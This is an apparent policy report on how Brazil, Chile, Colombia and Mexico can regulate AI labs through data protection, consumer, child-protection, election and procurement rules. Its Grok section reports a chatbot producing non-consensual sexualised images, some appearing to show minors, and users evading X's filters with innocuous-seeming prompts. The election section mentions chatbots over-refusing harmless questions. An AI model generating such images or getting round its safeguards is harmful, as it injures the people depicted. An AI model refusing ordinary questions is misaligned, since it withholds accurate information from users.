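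Decree 12.976 of 2026 then set duties on AI-generated intimate images. The ANPD began monitoring whether AI services, apps and app stores were ready to comply, and planned this work for June and July. A company can meet such duties with filters and a complaints channel, without changing its training data.

### Paying people for scans of their eyes

Brazil and Colombia have taken firmer action against World, a biometric data project developed by Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. World scans people's irises to confirm that each account belongs to a different person, and it rewards participants with cryptocurrency. It does not train frontier models on the scans, but the cases show what a data protection authority can do when it controls the point where data is collected.

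World began scanning people's irises in São Paulo in November 2024. In January 2025 the ANPD ordered the company to stop offering money or cryptocurrency in exchange for scans. The LGPD requires free consent for biometric data, and the agency thought payment could distort people's choice, especially if they needed the money. It was particularly concerned that people could not have their biometric data deleted or undo the effects of their consent. The company appealed, lost in February and paused its scans.

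Colombia's SIC opened a case in 2024 and in October 2025 ordered World to close its operation in the country immediately and permanently and to delete the sensitive data. Law 1581 provides for such a closure specifically where a company processes sensitive data. The companies could still appeal.

Tools for Humanity argued that it protected people by turning scans into anonymous codes and splitting these into encrypted fragments. A lab can make a similar argument about a model, whose weights are numbers rather than readable files. In both cases, the processing that the company says makes the data anonymous also prevents it from finding and deleting one person's data.

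The orders against World were easy to enforce because it needed cameras, premises and staff in Brazil and Colombia, whereas a lab can copy web pages without any of these.

### Other investigations by Colombia's SIC

The SIC has applied Law 1581 to foreign platforms. In 2019 it ordered Facebook to improve the security of Colombian users' data. In 2020 it held that Google had to comply with the law because it collected data from phones and computers in Colombia through cookies, small files that websites store on people's devices. In 2021 it gave WhatsApp similar instructions.

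The same reasoning covers conversations with a chatbot app, and the SIC has joined other Ibero-American authorities in investigating ChatGPT. But the orders against Facebook, Google and WhatsApp concerned the companies' own services, and the World case concerned scans made in Colombia. None of these cases settled whether the 2024 circular's rule on consent for online data binds a lab that uses a server abroad to copy a Colombian website.

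Fines are a minor threat. Law 1581 caps them at 2,000 monthly minimum wages, or roughly 700,000 dollars at the 2025 wage.

### Chile's new law, now due in October 2027

Chile's Law 21.719 was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, but Congress has passed a bill postponing it to 15 October 2027 (Zecchetto, 2026, *Congreso despacha proyecto que posterga la entrada en vigencia de la ley*). The president's government had proposed the delay, and as of 19 November the bill needed only his signature and publication in the official gazette (El Mostrador, 2026, *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales*).

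The government had asked for a slightly longer delay. Its bill reached Congress on 1 September and proposed a start date of 1 December 2027, according to the lawyers Flisfisch and Vilches (2026) in *Novedades Nueva Ley Protección de Datos Personales*. Associations of large companies had called for a postponement because the new data protection agency did not yet exist, although the law required it to be running by 1 June 2026 (Marusic, 2026, *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales*).

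Politics caused part of this gap. The president nominates the members of the agency's council, and two thirds of senators must approve them. Advantage Austria's *Ley 21.719 Proteccion de Datos Personales* (2026) records that the Senate rejected the first group in May. The delay bill enlarges the council from three members to five and provides for their appointment before the law takes effect, which gives the agency time to explain how it will apply the rules.

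Senado de Chile reports that Felipe Harboe, a former senator who helped propose the original law, suggested phasing it in while keeping its substantive rules in force. That would have protected people sooner, though without a regulator they would have had to go to court. Until October 2027, Chile will rely on its 1999 law, which provides for no supervisory authority or administrative fines.

Chile's new law, *Ley Núm. 21.719* (Diario Oficial, 2024), explicitly covers a company without an establishment in Chile if its processing is intended to offer goods or services to people there, even for free, or to monitor their behaviour. A chatbot with free Chilean accounts clearly qualifies. Web crawling is less certain. A lab could argue that it copied a Santiago newspaper to build a model for the whole world, not to serve or monitor Chileans. Chileans would reply that the lab sells them the resulting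 model. Brazil's law leaves less room for this argument because it covers the processing of data about people in the country, without requiring that the company intend to serve or monitor them.

Several other provisions of the Chilean law would matter for training:

- Personal data from publicly accessible sources, such as newspapers, remain under the law.
- The company has to be able to prove that its processing is lawful.
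- People can object at any time to processing based on legitimate interest. The company must then stop, unless it proves compelling reasons that outweigh the person's rights or needs the data for a legal claim.
- People can demand deletion if the company obtained or processed their data unlawfully.

Chile's right to object is stronger on paper than Brazil's. The LGPD lets people object to processing done without their consent only if the company has broken the law, whereas a Chilean would not have to show any violation. Chile's law also has exceptions that a lab could try to use, including one that lets a company refuse deletion if it needs the data for statistical or scientific purposes or for studies in the public interest. A commercial lab would struggle to fit its whole business into that exception, but a research partnership with a university might qualify.

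Processing data without a legal ground or disobeying a specific order from the data protection agency would be a serious violation. ANCI, the government's cybersecurity agency, gives the highest fine as 20,000 UTM in *Los avances que traerá la nueva ley de protección de datos personales* (2025), the same amount as in Chile's 2024 AI bill. For larger companies that repeat serious violations, the law allows fines of up to 2 or 4 per cent of annual revenue. A frontier lab might therefore treat a first fine as a minor cost but take a fine for a repeat violation seriously.

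### Mexico's law without an independent authority

Mexico replaced its data protection law for private parties in March 2025. An independent institute, INAI, enforced the earlier law until a constitutional reform abolished the institute and several other autonomous bodies. Its powers over personal data went to the Ministry of Anti-Corruption and Good Governance, whose head answers to the president.

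The government argued that the reform would save money and remove duplication. Critics said a ministry could hesitate to investigate companies that the government wants to attract or buy from, and might use its powers selectively. That concern applies to AI labs because federal offices are potential customers. But a ministry with the president's support might have more influence over a foreign company than a small institute that the government was trying to close.

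Mexican law also makes it easier for a lab to use personal data lawfully than Brazilian or Chilean law does. Tacit consent is enough for most ordinary data, so a company can generally process it if the company publishes a privacy notice and the person does not object. It needs no consent for data from sources that the law opens to the public, but a website does not automatically count as one. People can, however, object to automated processing that evaluates them without human intervention and significantly affects them.

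Mexico's current data protection law has no explicit clause on foreign companies that serve people in the country. The regulation under the old law covered companies abroad that used means located in Mexico. That could include an app on a Mexican phone, but probably not a web crawler running in Virginia. Fines can reach 320,000 daily reference units, about 36 million pesos or 2 million dollars at 2025 values, and can double for sensitive data.

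| | Main statute | Reach over a company abroad | Regulator | Highest ordinary fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | LGPD, in force since 2020 | Serves people in Brazil, processes data about people there, or collects data there | ANPD | 2 per cent of Brazilian revenue, up to 50 million reais (9 million dollars) |
| Chile | Law 21.719, from 15 October 2027 | Offers goods or services to people in Chile, or monitors them | New agency, not yet running | 20,000 UTM (over 1.4 million dollars) |
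| Colombia | Law 1581 of 2012 | Processing in Colombia, including collection from devices there | SIC | 2,000 monthly minimum wages (0.7 million dollars in 2025) |
| Mexico | Federal law of 2025 | No explicit clause | Ministry of Anti-Corruption and Good Governance | 36 million pesos (2 million dollars in 2025), double for sensitive data |

### Removing a person from a trained model

An order to delete personal data works well for a database, where an engineer can find a person's record and erase it. A model's weights contain no such record, because each training example slightly adjusts a very large number of values, and each value reflects many examples.

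Some training data can nevertheless be recovered from a model. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages from its training data, including people's names and telephone numbers. Removing duplicates from the training set reduces memorisation, since models tend to memorise text that is repeated. A model may therefore retain little about a private person whose name appears once, but a good deal about a local politician or the victim of a widely reported crime.

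A lab that receives a valid deletion request has several options, none of them ideal:

- It can retrain the model without the person's data. This is the surest method, but nobody would spend millions of dollars on retraining to satisfy one request.
- It can train separate parts of a system on separate portions of the data, so that it only has to retrain one part. Researchers have shown that this works for smaller models, but it can reduce quality and requires planning from the start.
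- It can adjust the finished weights so that the model no longer reproduces the information, a technique called machine unlearning. In a 2024 test, researchers taught models about 200 invented authors and then tried to make them forget some. None of the basic methods they tried worked well.
- It can filter the output. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its replies when it tried to write certain people's names. The filter hid the information without removing it, and also affected other people with the same names.

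Lawyers disagree about whether a model's weights are personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, so a person's right to deletion covers the lab's datasets and the chatbot's replies but not the model. Later that year, the EU's data protection authorities concluded that the answer depends on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the particular model. Latin American regulators could adopt the second position fairly easily. Chile's law, for instance, treats data as anonymous only if the anonymization is irreversible, and it isn't if the model recites a person's telephone number.

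This dispute matters less in practice as labs come to replace their models every few months. A lab can remove a person's page from its training data before it trains the next model, even if it does nothing to the current one. Regulators could therefore ask for a deadline by which no model on the market contains the unlawful data. This would be cheaper for the lab than immediate retraining and more useful to the person than a filter. A deadline would not help with weights the lab has already published.

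### Objections that few people make

Data protection authorities tend to accept an opt-out as a safeguard, but an opt-out only helps people who learn about it in time. Data Privacy Brasil argues in *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) that the right to object has worked badly in Brazil as companies such as X, LinkedIn and Meta have begun to train on users' data by default. It considers the ANPD's action insufficient when several companies do this at once, and asked deputies to add to PL 2338 an express right to object to the use of personal data in AI datasets and training.

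That right would remove the need to prove a violation first. Individuals would still have to contact each lab separately, often without knowing which ones held their data. A single public register, where people could object once for all companies, would be more effective. But the register would need enough information to identify the people who objected, which creates its own privacy risk.

Companies can reasonably defend the opt-out by arguing that if they had to ask everyone first, most people would ignore the question, and models might learn less about Brazilian Portuguese, local institutions and everyday life. This argument is strongest for public text about general subjects and much weaker for family photographs, details of health problems and posts by children, which add little that a lab could not learn from other material.

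### Data that a lab collects abroad

Brazilian deputies are considering a bill, PL 6706/25, that would amend the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on internet rights, to state explicitly that the rules on protecting and processing data also cover the data that AI systems use. Deputy Amom Mandel proposed the bill, and the Chamber's science committee approved a rewritten version in August 2026, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* (2026). At that point, the bill still had further stages ahead in Congress.

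The LGPD has no exemption for AI, so the bill would mainly confirm the current position. Its choice of statute could matter more, because the Marco Civil applies Brazilian law to foreign internet companies that serve the Brazilian public if at least one step in the collection or processing of data takes place in Brazil. That rule would strengthen a case about conversations with a chatbot. A lab that copied a Brazilian forum from a server in another country would still argue that no step took place in Brazil.

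Compliance with even a clear rule would be hard to check. Labs rarely publish their full datasets, so a regulator often cannot tell whether they include a particular site. It can ask the lab, test whether the model recites passages from the site, or examine public web collections that many labs have used. Meta's case was unusually easy because the company had announced its plans in a privacy policy. A lab that describes its sources only as "publicly available data" gives the regulator much less information.

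Few authorities have enough specialists for such inquiries. Chile's agency has no council yet, and Mexico's ministry handles both data protection and anti-corruption work. Brazil's government promised the ANPD 200 new posts in 2025, when it made the ANPD a regulatory agency. But the ANPD also has new work, including supervising online platforms under decrees it began to monitor in 2026. Inspectors assigned to check app stores for intimate deepfakes have less time to examine a lab's training data.

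## Can consumer, child-protection and election rules change what a chatbot does?

Consumer, child-protection and election rules can change what a chatbot does, because they apply to the answers and images users receive. A company can comply by adding filters, refusals or age checks, or by withdrawing a feature, without changing its training data. Brazil's clearest test began in January 2026, when three authorities told the social network X to stop its chatbot, Grok, from making sexualised images of real people. X announced a worldwide fix, but Reuters reporters and Brazilian officials obtained such images afterwards.

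### Liability without fault in the Consumer Code

Brazil's Consumer Code of 1990 makes suppliers strictly liable for harm from defective products and services. This means an injured person must show that a defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. Negligence would be very hard to prove against a frontier lab, since outsiders rarely see how a lab tested its model.

A service is defective if it is less safe than consumers can reasonably expect, considering how the supplier provides it and which risks are normal for it. For example, a man in Fortaleza might ask a chatbot how to clean a water tank, follow the answer and inhale toxic gas. To win in court, he would need a copy of the conversation, his medical records and probably an expert to confirm that the recommended mixture produced the gas. A judge could shift the burden of proof to the company if his account was plausible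 or he was in a weak position to prove it.

The company could escape liability by proving that the service had no defect, or that the man or a third party was solely to blame. It would probably point to its on-screen warning that the chatbot makes mistakes. The warning would help somewhat, because it lowers the level of safety users can expect, but the Code voids contract terms that exclude a supplier's liability. A court is also unlikely to accept cleaning advice that could poison someone as a normal risk.

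Article 17 gives the same protection to every victim of a defective service, including people who never used it. This matters for image generators because the woman in a faked nude photograph is rarely the person who requested it.

Courts often award compensation years after the harm, and a single award is trivial for a large lab. Collective cases can have more effect because prosecutors and consumer associations can ask a court to order changes to a service on behalf of everyone it affects. Senacon, Brazil's national consumer secretariat, can also suspend a service or fine the supplier up to about 14 million reais (2.5 million dollars).

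### Free accounts and suppliers abroad

Free chatbots almost certainly fall under the Code, even though it defines a service as an activity supplied for payment. In 2012, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice held that Google's free search service was covered because payment includes indirect gains. The television presenter Xuxa Meneghel had sued Google over search results, and she lost on other grounds. A lab also gains indirectly from free users, by showing them advertisements, learning from their conversations or persuading some of them to subscribe.

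Being based abroad does not protect the lab much either. Brazilian courts can hear a consumer's claim against a foreign supplier if the consumer lives in Brazil. The Marco Civil applies consumer law to online services, and its rule on foreign companies also covers those with an affiliate established in Brazil. The companies in a supply chain share liability, so the man in Fortaleza could sue a Brazilian firm that offered the lab's model in its own app. If he sued only the lab, he might win but struggle to collect the money.

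### The complaints about Grok

X's users can ask Grok to edit photographs and post the results publicly. At the end of December 2025, many began asking it to undress people in photographs. Elon Musk, who controls X, drew attention to the feature by sharing a Grok image that showed both him in a bikini and a rocket topped with a woman's undressed body. *Grok, sexualização e nudez infantil* (Feitoza and Lins, 2026) begins its legal analysis with that image.

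*X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* (Dias, 2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made more than 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including 23,000 that appeared to show minors. *Relatório Flash*, by Brazil's best-known consumer institute, Idec, cites a newspaper story that Grok produced 6,700 illegal sexual images an hour, against 79 for its rivals combined. If that comparison is even roughly right, X's weak safeguards caused most of the problem. Yasmin Curzi, a legal researcher at the University of Virginia, told Dias that rival image generators already had the filters that Grok lacked.

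In early January, Idec asked federal prosecutors to investigate Grok and suspend it in Brazil. The governing Workers' Party and the left-wing congresswoman Érika Hilton sent similar requests. One complaint to the ANPD was that Grok edited other people's photographs without effective checks on their consent, their age or the purpose of the edit.

### What the authorities demanded

On 20 January the ANPD, Senacon and the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office sent X's Brazilian subsidiary a joint five-part recommendation. The company had until 27 January to confirm that it had carried out the first part and to propose a timetable for the others.

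| Demand | Timing | How X could comply |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Grok from producing sexualised images, video or audio of children, or of identifiable adults without their permission | Immediately, in every plan and version | Refusals and filters |
| Find, review and delete such material already on X | Procedures within 30 days | Moderation |
| Enforce X's own rules on non-consensual nudity and child exploitation | Urgently, with monthly reports from the end of February | Account suspensions |
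| Give people an effective way to complain about fake sexualised images of themselves | Company to propose a date | A form, and staff to answer it |
| Write a data protection impact report on Grok's image generation | Company to propose a date | Documentation |

X could meet all five demands without retraining a model. The words "every plan and version" mattered because X had responded to the first complaints by limiting some image functions to paying subscribers, who could still misuse them.

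The authorities relied on several statutes. They argued that a service that sexualises people's photographs without consent fails the Consumer Code's safety requirements. They also noted that X's published policies already prohibited such images, so X might be misleading consumers by tolerating them. This second argument could apply to any lab, since labs publish policies on what their models may not do. It would let a consumer authority hold a lab to its own policies without first writing a rule for AI.

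Idec had wanted a suspension and called the recommendation "a polite letter to a forest fire". The criticism is partly fair, because a recommendation does not bind the company, although ignoring it can lead to lawsuits and fines. The ANPD had been firmer with Meta in 2024, when it issued a binding order backed by a daily fine.

### What X changed, and whether it worked

X's Brazilian subsidiary told the government that the @Grok account was like any other user's account and that xAI, a separate company, operated it. It said it had neither the technical nor the legal means to intervene. The Justice Ministry's digital rights secretariat replied that X had mischaracterised its service and that the failure of its safeguards showed a design defect. A defect is one of the things a victim has to prove under the Consumer Code. Brazilian courts have also previously refused to treat companies in the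 same group as unrelated.

On 15 January X announced measures to stop Grok from undressing real people in countries where this is illegal, although Firstpost noted that it was unclear where they applied. In its letter of 27 January, X claimed that since 20 January it had blocked all users worldwide from generating non-consensual images of real people. It also reported removing 5,300 posts and suspending 730 accounts. X admitted that users got around its safeguards with apparently harmless requests and that its system had difficulty distinguishing levels of clothing.

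Six Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves on 14–16 January and again on 27–28 January, asking for sexually provocative or humiliating poses. Dias reports that Grok complied in 29 of 43 attempts. The second round came a week after the claimed worldwide block, and Reuters concluded that Grok was still producing such images. The test shows that the block was easy to get around, but it was small and the reporters were trying to make Grok fail, so it does not measure how often ordinary requests succeeded. The Brazilian authorities' tests also found continuing failures.

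On 11 February the three authorities rejected X's response as too vague and told it to block the images immediately. X had five days to prove that its safeguards worked, and it had to report each month how many posts it had removed and how many accounts it had suspended. The authorities threatened daily fines and lawsuits. AFP's *Brazil orders X to 'immediately' block Grok sexualized deepfakes* (2026) described Brazil as the latest of several countries to press Musk over the tool. Indonesia had blocked Grok entirely in January. X would probably have tightened its filters even without Brazil, so the worldwide changes are weak evidence of Brazilian influence.

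It is unclear whether X met the five-day deadline or ever paid a fine. In June, *Investigação mostra que IA de Elon Musk continua a gerar nudes falsos* (Salvatico, 2026) described an investigation that found Grok still creating and hosting pornographic deepfakes of celebrities and female politicians. So five months of pressure had at best reduced the problem.

### A ban by decree

President Lula's government then turned the demands on X into a rule for every AI service. Article 9 of the Brazilian government's *Decreto nº 12.976, de 20 de maio de 2026* (2026) forbids internet services from using AI to generate or modify another person's intimate content. Article 10 requires services that offer AI functions to identify and block requests for such content. These safeguards must be proportionate to the service's traffic and risk, so ChatGPT would need stronger ones than a small photo app. The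 decree took effect in July.

The decree's definition of intimate content includes text as well as images, video and audio, and covers any "sexualising context", not only nudity. A chatbot that wrote an erotic story about a real actress could therefore break the rule. Article 9 contains no exception for consenting adults. But it refers to the "victim", which suggests that the government had non-consensual material in mind. The ANPD could settle the point when it writes the detailed regulation.

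A company could challenge the ban itself. Under Brazil's constitution, a presidential decree may only implement statutes, and this decree is based on the Marco Civil, which does not mention AI-generated images. The government could answer that the decree spells out duties that follow from existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and violence against women. That answer is convincing for sexual images of real people, because creating or distributing them is often a crime anyway, but it is less convincing for text.

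The plan that the ANPD (2026) signed in August shows how it intended to check compliance:

- Staff would see which risky apps were still available in Apple's and Google's stores, using information from Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organisation.
- The stores would supply Brazilian download figures for April to July 2026, along with the developers' contact details.
- The ANPD would select apps that covered at least 95 per cent of downloads and ask their developers what safeguards they had.
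- It would analyse the answers by November and pass suspected violations to its enforcement staff.

Download figures are a sensible way to find the most popular apps, but they miss tools people use through a website and models they run on their own computers. The ANPD also asked for yes-or-no answers where possible, with a short explanation. A developer can truthfully answer that it has a filter even if the filter rarely works. Repeated tests like those the agency ran on Grok would produce better evidence but take more staff time.

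### Meta's childlike chatbots

Before the Grok case, Brazil had already had a dispute with Meta over chatbots' behaviour. In August 2025 the Attorney General's Office, which represents the federal government in legal matters, demanded that Meta remove chatbots that simulated sexual conversations while using childlike language and appearance, as Brasil de Fato's *Brazil* (2025) reported. Users had created the chatbots with Meta's tools, and other people could talk to them on its platforms.

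The demand was an extrajudicial notice, a formal letter that warns a company before a possible lawsuit. Meta replied that its policies on how AI characters may respond were clear and already prohibited such content. It is unclear whether Meta removed every character the government complained about. Later in August, Meta announced that it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and talk of self-harm with teenagers. In January 2026, it said it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide.

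The Brazilian notice probably played only a small part in these decisions. In the same week of August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and US senators demanded an investigation. The notice could still help in a later case, because Meta can no longer claim it did not know about the characters.

### The child-protection statute

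Congress was debating children's online safety in the same month. After a video by the influencer Felca about the sexualisation of children caused a public outcry, both houses quickly passed PL 2628, a bill the Senate had been considering since 2022. Lula signed it on 17 September 2025 as Law 15.211, known as the ECA Digital after the older children's statute, the ECA. It took effect in March 2026.

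The law applies to digital products and services that are aimed at minors or that minors are likely to use, wherever the supplier is based. Whether minors are "likely" to use a service depends on how attractive it is to them, how easily they can access it and how great the risks are. A general chatbot that accepts 13-year-olds, or that checks age only by asking for a date of birth, would almost certainly qualify, but a programming tool that companies buy for their staff probably would not.

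Companies that fall under the law have to do the following, among other things:

- design their services to prevent and reduce risks such as sexual exploitation, violence, self-harm and compulsive use;
- give minors the most protective privacy settings by default;
- check age reliably, without relying on the user's own declaration, before showing pornography and other material that is illegal for minors;
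- provide tools that let parents supervise and limit use; and
- report apparent sexual exploitation of children to the authorities.

A chatbot company could follow these rules without training a separate model by estimating users' ages and giving minors a version with stricter instructions, filters and time limits. Adults would see little difference unless the company misjudged their age. Some would then have to show an identity document or a selfie, which creates a privacy risk.

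Data Privacy Brasil's *ECA Digital em prática* (2026) explains that the law left several duties in general terms. The Brazilian government's *Decreto nº 12.880, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026) gives more detail on them, particularly on design, access to content, governance and accountability. Services with more than a million registered users under 18 in Brazil must publish a report every six months. According to the ANPD, the report must describe how the company assessed risks to children's safety and health, and what it found.

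The ANPD can warn a company or fine it up to 10 per cent of its group's revenue in Brazil, with a limit of 50 million reais per violation. If the company has no Brazilian revenue, the fine is 10 to 1,000 reais for each registered user, with the same limit. A lab with 5 million free chatbot accounts in Brazil and no declared revenue there would reach the limit even at the minimum rate. Only a court can impose the law's penalties of suspending or banning a service.

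| Statute | What authorities can ask of a chatbot | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Code | Safety, clear information and honest advertising | About 14 million reais |
| LGPD | Lawful use of personal data, including in fake images | 2 per cent of Brazilian revenue, up to 50 million reais per violation |
| Law 15.211 | Protection of minors by design, age checks and parental tools | 10 per cent of Brazilian revenue, up to 50 million reais per violation |
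| Marco Civil | Compliance with Brazilian rules on privacy and user data | 10 per cent of the group's Brazilian revenue |

The Marco Civil has the highest potential fine for a large company because it sets no limit in reais. But its penalties cover breaches of its articles on data and privacy, so a lab could dispute whether they apply to harmful answers that involve no personal data.

### A representative in Brazil

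Law 15.211 also requires foreign suppliers to keep a legal representative in Brazil who can receive court papers, answer the authorities on the company's behalf and assume its responsibilities before them. This removes a long-standing obstacle to bringing cases against foreign internet companies. Without a representative, a Brazilian court may have to send documents abroad through diplomatic or judicial channels, which can take many months.

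A company can meet the duty to appoint a representative without opening an office, because a law firm can fill the role. The firm's staff will know no more about the model than X's subsidiary claimed to know about Grok, so a representative helps more with starting a case than with changing a model. If the foreign company has a branch or office in Brazil, the law makes that branch or office jointly liable for the fine.

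The ANPD (2026) planned for the possibility that some companies had not complied. In a parallel inquiry into social networks, it listed Brazilian company numbers for X, TikTok and others, but none for Discord, Snapchat or Telegram. It planned to notify companies with a Brazilian address by post and the rest by email, and to publish the notice officially if that failed. A company that still did not respond would lose its chance to be heard, but the ANPD would still need a way to collect any fine.

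### Checks on chatbots in 2026

Brazil's ANPD has begun to apply the child-protection law to the main AI assistants. According to MLex's *Brazil's ANPD begins monitoring digital platforms, AI tools, app stores* (2026), the agency began reviewing 22 services on 21 August, including seven AI tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Perplexity. Each company had 10 business days to reply. The list includes X but has no separate entry for Grok.

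Panho (2026) reported in *Novo 'xerife' das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT* that the ANPD had just suspended live streams on Discord. This gave the companies a reason to answer carefully, since it showed that the agency was willing to stop a single feature. Suspending a feature is a more realistic threat to a chatbot than banning the whole service, because it harms fewer ordinary users and so loses the regulator less public support.

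More detailed rules may follow. The ANPD's draft regulatory agenda includes an item on automated interactions with minors, which covers subjects including algorithmic risk assessment and minimum safeguards. On 27 November, Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026) reported that the ANPD, the Justice Ministry and the Federal Police were checking platforms' safeguards against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Reports of sexual exploitation of minors were rising at the time.

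Baker McKenzie's *Brazil new rules for internet application providers* (2026) described the ANPD's workload as growing quickly, and that workload may limit these checks. Reviewing written answers from 22 services is manageable, but testing seven chatbots in Portuguese, with accounts for different ages and after every major update, would need a permanent technical team.

### Who is responsible for what a chatbot writes?

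Since 2014, article 19 of Brazil's Marco Civil had generally protected platforms from liability for their users' posts unless they disobeyed a court order to remove them. On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Court held the article partly unconstitutional because it did not sufficiently protect fundamental rights. Platforms can now be liable if they fail to remove criminal content after a private notice, though liability for offences against honour, such as defamation, still depends on a court order. For particularly serious crimes, including sexual crimes against children and crimes against women, platforms must also act to prevent mass circulation. They are liable for a "systemic failure" to do so, but not for every isolated post.

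The ruling concerned content from third parties, so it does not directly settle who is responsible for an AI system's answers. The court presumed platforms liable for illegal content that artificial distribution networks spread, and gave chatbots and robots as examples. The justices apparently meant automated accounts that flood a network with messages, not an assistant that answers one person's question.

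In the Grok case, the authorities argued that article 19 did not protect X because its tool makes the images users request, so X is a co-author and not merely a host. Mariana Valente, a law professor at the University of St. Gallen, made the same point to Dias and added that Grok posted the result automatically. The authorities also argued that even if a court treated the images as users' content, the Supreme Court's ruling would oblige X to prevent their mass circulation. X replied that the ruling was still open to appeal and that the authorities were enforcing it too early.

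The co-author argument seems stronger, and it would affect every AI company. A lab whose model writes the answer cannot easily claim to be a neutral carrier. It would also face strict liability under the Consumer Code, whereas the Supreme Court expressly excluded strict liability from its new rules for platforms. A lab could therefore face stricter liability for its chatbot's words than a social network faces for an identical user post. Some difference is reasonable because the lab controls the model, but courts will have to decide what to do when a user works hard to defeat the safeguards.

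The Brazilian government's *Decreto nº 12.975, de 20 de maio de 2026* (2026) turned the platform duties into regulations and assigned the ANPD to enforce them. Its companion decree on intimate content matters more for AI services because it covers generating material as well as circulating it.

### The 2026 election rules

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, the TSE, issues binding rules before each election. In 2024 it required campaigns to label AI-generated material, banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, and barred campaign chatbots from impersonating the candidate or another real person. Those duties fell mostly on campaigns and social networks, so a lab could comply by doing little more than making its chatbot refuse to imitate politicians.

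The rules for October 2026 went further. Press reports of the court's March vote described a ban on AI providers suggesting candidates to voters, even when a user asks. The court also banned the circulation of new AI-altered material showing candidates from 72 hours before the election until 24 hours after it. The ban on suggestions is unusual because it applies to private conversations that users start, and because the company has no candidate to promote.

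Supporters of the ban can argue that one company's model may advise millions of voters at once, and that nobody outside the company can see whether the advice favours one side. Opponents can reply that adults are free to ask a friend or a newspaper for the same advice. A ban may also deprive people of help comparing long party programmes.

The line between a voting suggestion and factual information is hard to draw in practice. A chatbot can easily refuse to answer "Who should I vote for?" A voter who lists her views on taxes, crime and abortion and asks which programme fits them best is also asking for a suggestion, but a factual comparison would give her nearly the same answer. A cautious company may refuse all questions about the election, as Google has done with Gemini in many countries. That would satisfy the rule, but the chatbot would also withhold accurate information on polling places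 and procedures.

X (2026) published a compliance plan for the election campaign that covered both its social network and Grok. The plan adopted the TSE's principle that companies may choose their own technical solutions and should describe each measure by its intended result. It also accepted that X's operators are internet service providers under the Marco Civil, and cited xAI's terms of service alongside X's own. Seven months earlier, X's Brazilian subsidiary had told the government that Grok was another company's business. The election rules, which required companies to accept their duties in writing, thus produced a clearer statement of responsibility than January's exchange of letters.

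The plan describes X's intentions, and it is unclear how Grok and other chatbots answered voters before the two rounds on 4 and 25 October. A useful test would put the same questions to each chatbot many times, in Portuguese and from Brazilian connections, and compare direct requests for advice with indirect ones. Testers would also need to record how often each chatbot refused harmless questions, because one that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

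### The AI consumer bill and the neighbouring countries

The Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers in June 2026, but the bill still has to pass the Chamber and then the Senate. The Consumer Code already requires safe services, clear information and honest advertising, so a new statute would add most by making these duties specific. For example, it could give consumers a right to a record of their conversation with a company's chatbot, which the man in Fortaleza would need for his lawsuit.

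The consumer agencies of Chile, Colombia and Mexico appear to have taken no action like Brazil's against Grok. Chile's agency, Sernac, issued a circular in 2022 that explains how consumer law applies to AI systems. The circular guides Sernac's own officials but does not bind companies, and Sernac generally has to ask a court to impose a fine. Chilean consumer law covers people who obtain a service through a transaction for value, so a lab could argue that the law does not cover users of free accounts. Sernac would then have to persuade a judge that users' data counts as payment.

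Colombia's consumer statute, Law 1480 of 2011, protects anyone who uses a product as its final recipient, whether or not they paid. But its duties for online sellers apply only to suppliers located in Colombia, so they don't cover a lab that serves Colombians from California. The SIC can both decide individual consumer claims as a judge and fine companies, so it could order a refund and investigate the same product. In Mexico, the consumer agency Profeco enforces rules that require clear terms and truthful information in online transactions. These rules could help a subscriber whom a lab misled about its chatbot's abilities, but would do little for a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered, because she bought nothing from the lab.

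## What can governments demand as buyers?

A government that buys an AI system can set conditions that no general AI law in Brazil, Chile, Colombia or Mexico yet imposes on a foreign lab, such as test results in Spanish or notice before a model changes. It can usually get terms on data, records and support, but it has much less power over the model itself, because Latin American governments spend little by the labs' standards and often buy through intermediaries.

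### How buying differs from regulating

Unlike a regulation, which covers every company within its scope, a contract binds only a supplier that wants the sale. Purchasing laws already let a ministry set technical requirements without a new statute. If the supplier breaks a term, the ministry can withhold payment or end the contract.

Contract terms cover only the system a ministry buys. If Chile's health ministry bought a chatbot that refuses to recommend doses of medicine, a patient using the same lab's app at home or a nurse using a free account at work would still get the ordinary version.

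Purchasing law also limits what a buyer can demand. Requirements normally have to relate to the product and treat bidders equally. A ministry buying software to handle complaints can ask for tests of that software, but it would struggle to justify a demand about how a lab trains its other models. A losing bidder could challenge such a demand.

### What a buyer can ask at each stage

In early 2026 the Organization of Ibero-American States (OEI), an intergovernmental body, sought a consultant on behalf of Chile's schools regulator to design and pilot an AI system for handling complaints. The tender document, OEI's *Pliego de Bases y Condiciones* (2026), has sections on responsible AI, incident notice, a software declaration and data protection. A complaint may describe the abuse of a named child, so a system that marked it as routine could do serious harm.

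A consultant in this position would probably build on another company's model. The table lists what such a buyer could ask for and who could supply it.

| Stage | What the buyer can ask for | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Needs assessment | Evidence that AI suits the task; a review of the available data; an impact assessment | The buyer's own staff |
| Tender terms | Data location; no training on government data; error rates in Chilean Spanish | The consultant, with documents from the lab or cloud company |
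| Evaluation | A trial on old complaints | Every bidder |
| Contract | Logs; prompt notice of incidents; advance notice of model changes | The consultant, as far as its own suppliers' terms allow |
| Audit | Samples of results; security reports; access to records | The consultant for its software, the lab for the model |
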